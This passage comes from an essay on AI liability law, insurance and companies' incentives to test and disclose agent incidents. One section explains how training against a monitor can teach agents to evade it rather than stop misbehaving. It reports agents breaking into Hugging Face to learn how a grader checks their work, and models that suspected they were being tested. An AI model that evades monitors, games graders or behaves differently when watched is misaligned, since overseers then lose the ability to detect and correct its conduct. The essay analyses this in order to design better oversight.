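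Insurers now offer far less cover than Trout's minimum. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million, one-fortieth of that minimum, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The head of another AI insurer said the cover the biggest companies want "just doesn't exist".

Insurers have good reasons to hesitate to cover AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to future losses. More than 80% of businesses' AI deployments also depend on three model providers. House fires rarely strike all of an insurer's customers at once, but one flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of businesses at the same time.

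### Passing the bill to customers

While Hawley's bill would increase companies' liability, some AI companies are using contracts to reduce theirs. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, quotes a large provider's terms that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under30CEO's *AI Liability* reports that Meta's new terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, require customers to cover Meta's losses and legal fees when someone makes a claim over Meta's business agents. OpenAI's terms for a similar product make businesses give up certain claims connected with their agents. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed this waiver on the day Digiday first asked about it.

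In theory, these terms need not make agents less safe. A customer who has to pay for the harm in the first example should be willing to pay up to $1.5 million a year more for an agent with the precaution. The developer wouldn't pay for accidents, but it could charge more for a safer agent. This works only if the customer can tell which agent is safer. A five-person company that wants a chatbot probably can't, and it certainly can't retrain the model.

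A contract also cannot remove the rights of people who never signed it. If a customer's agent harms a stranger, the stranger can still try to sue the developer. The developer's right to recover the money from the customer is worth little if the customer is bankrupt.

### Reasons to find out less and say less

Liability for negligence can discourage a company from looking for problems, because a company that finds a fault and releases its agent anyway looks worse in court than one that never found it. A court can also treat a failure to test as careless, but only if it can say how much testing would have been enough. Strict liability removes this incentive because the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the fault.

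Making a company pay for the harm its agent causes does not remove the company's reason to hide an incident that has already happened. Suppose an agent has caused $50 million of harm, and the victim has a 50% chance of tracing it to the company without help. The company pays $50 million if it admits what happened, but expects to pay only $25 million if it keeps quiet. An extra penalty for concealment, paid only if the harm is traced, would have to exceed $50 million for disclosure to be cheaper.

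Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that President Trump's AI task force told developers in October that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences.

David Sacks, a member of the task force, suggested that an insurer could in some cases use a company's internal safety report to deny cover to its executives. He meant this to strengthen a voluntary safety agreement, and it might, but it would also give executives a reason to prefer that nobody wrote such reports.

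Trout and colleagues would make companies disclose severe incidents and let them report less severe ones anonymously, as pilots can report mistakes to NASA. Anonymity seems sensible for near misses, which the people at risk may never hear about. It would be harder to defend where someone has suffered a loss and needs to know whom to sue.

### Misconduct that only seems to disappear

A company might respond to penalties as Hawley hopes, by spending heavily on training, and still end up with an agent that has the wrong goals. Suppose an agent attempts a break-in in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and the company's monitor catches 80 of those attempts. The company then trains the agent by penalising every attempt the monitor catches. In the next 1,000 runs, the monitor catches only four.

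If the monitor still catches 80% of attempts, four detections mean the agent made about five attempts, and the training has worked well. But the agent may have learned to avoid the monitor. If the monitor now catches only 10%, the same four detections mean the agent made about 40. The company sees the same drop in detected attempts in both cases, and so does a court that can punish only the misconduct someone detects.

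This worry is more than theoretical. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how a grader might check their work. UK AISI could not rule out something similar in the newer Claude models, which attacked less but suspected more often that they were being tested.

In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarises his proposal, Weil agrees that companies might eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. That is the right condition, but a court would find it very hard to apply. The court would have to know whether a change in training removed a bad goal or only one of its symptoms, and the developer often doesn't know this itself.

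### Oil wells, passwords and hospitals

Some of the best evidence that financial responsibility changes companies' conduct comes from Texas. A 2001 law made oil and gas companies there buy insurance for damage they could not afford to pay for (American Economic Association). *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that after the law, small companies produced less and their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

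The AI industry might respond the same way, with riskier companies doing less and safer ones doing more. That would reduce harm even if no company changed how it trained its models. It would also concentrate the industry in fewer companies, which is similar to Frazier's worry about small developers.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout and colleagues credit a project that pooled data from medical malpractice claims with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths. But in a review of research on product liability, Trout finds that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on safety.

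Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, so that a stolen password is no longer enough to get into an account. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance, arguing that insurers will struggle to work out how risky a particular AI company is. Trout accepts much of this, but replies that an insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly what it is worth.

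An insurer can easily check whether a login requires a second code, but it can't yet check an agent's goals in the same way. These examples are therefore much stronger evidence that penalties can improve containment, monitoring and testing than that they can improve alignment.

### What AI companies have done since July 2026

OpenAI has defended itself against a lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology by pointing to its technical report on the incident, its decision to slow development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Dickinson Wright adds that the company has notified dozens of outside organisations affected by its agents. Since 20 November, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model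 Access* (2026).

Rival companies have also changed what they ask of governments. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development. *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI Models* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants officials to be able to seek court orders against the release of risky models.

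We would expect these changes if liability worked, but they are weak evidence that it did, because OpenAI also faced bad publicity, worried customers and the threat of new laws, and no court has yet made it pay for the attack. Weil would reply that the expectation of liability is what matters. But Eastland found few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm, so that expectation is still vague.

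Most of the changes also concern access, disclosure or the speed of development. OpenAI's plan to reward models for asking for help or stopping safely is different, because it might affect what its agents try to do. The company has not published enough to show whether the plan works.

### How to find out

Boomhower could compare oil companies because the Texas law affected small ones much more than large ones. Researchers studying AI agents could similarly compare developers whose liability changes by different amounts, for instance because only some have to buy insurance. They would learn little from comparing American states, since developers generally sell the same model in all of them.

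Researchers would need to know how much each developer spent on training, testing and containment before and after the change in penalties. They would also need two measures of the models' misconduct, one from the developer's own tests and one from hidden tests run by outsiders, which the developer could not use in training. The outsiders should test each model with and without its usual safeguards, to distinguish improvements in its goals from improvements in the safeguards.

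If spending did not rise, the expected penalty was probably too small or the race too intense. If spending rose but misconduct fell only in the developer's own tests, the developer had probably taught its agents to pass those tests. Hawley's prediction would be well supported if misconduct also fell in the hidden tests while the safeguards were off and the agents showed no sign of suspecting a test.
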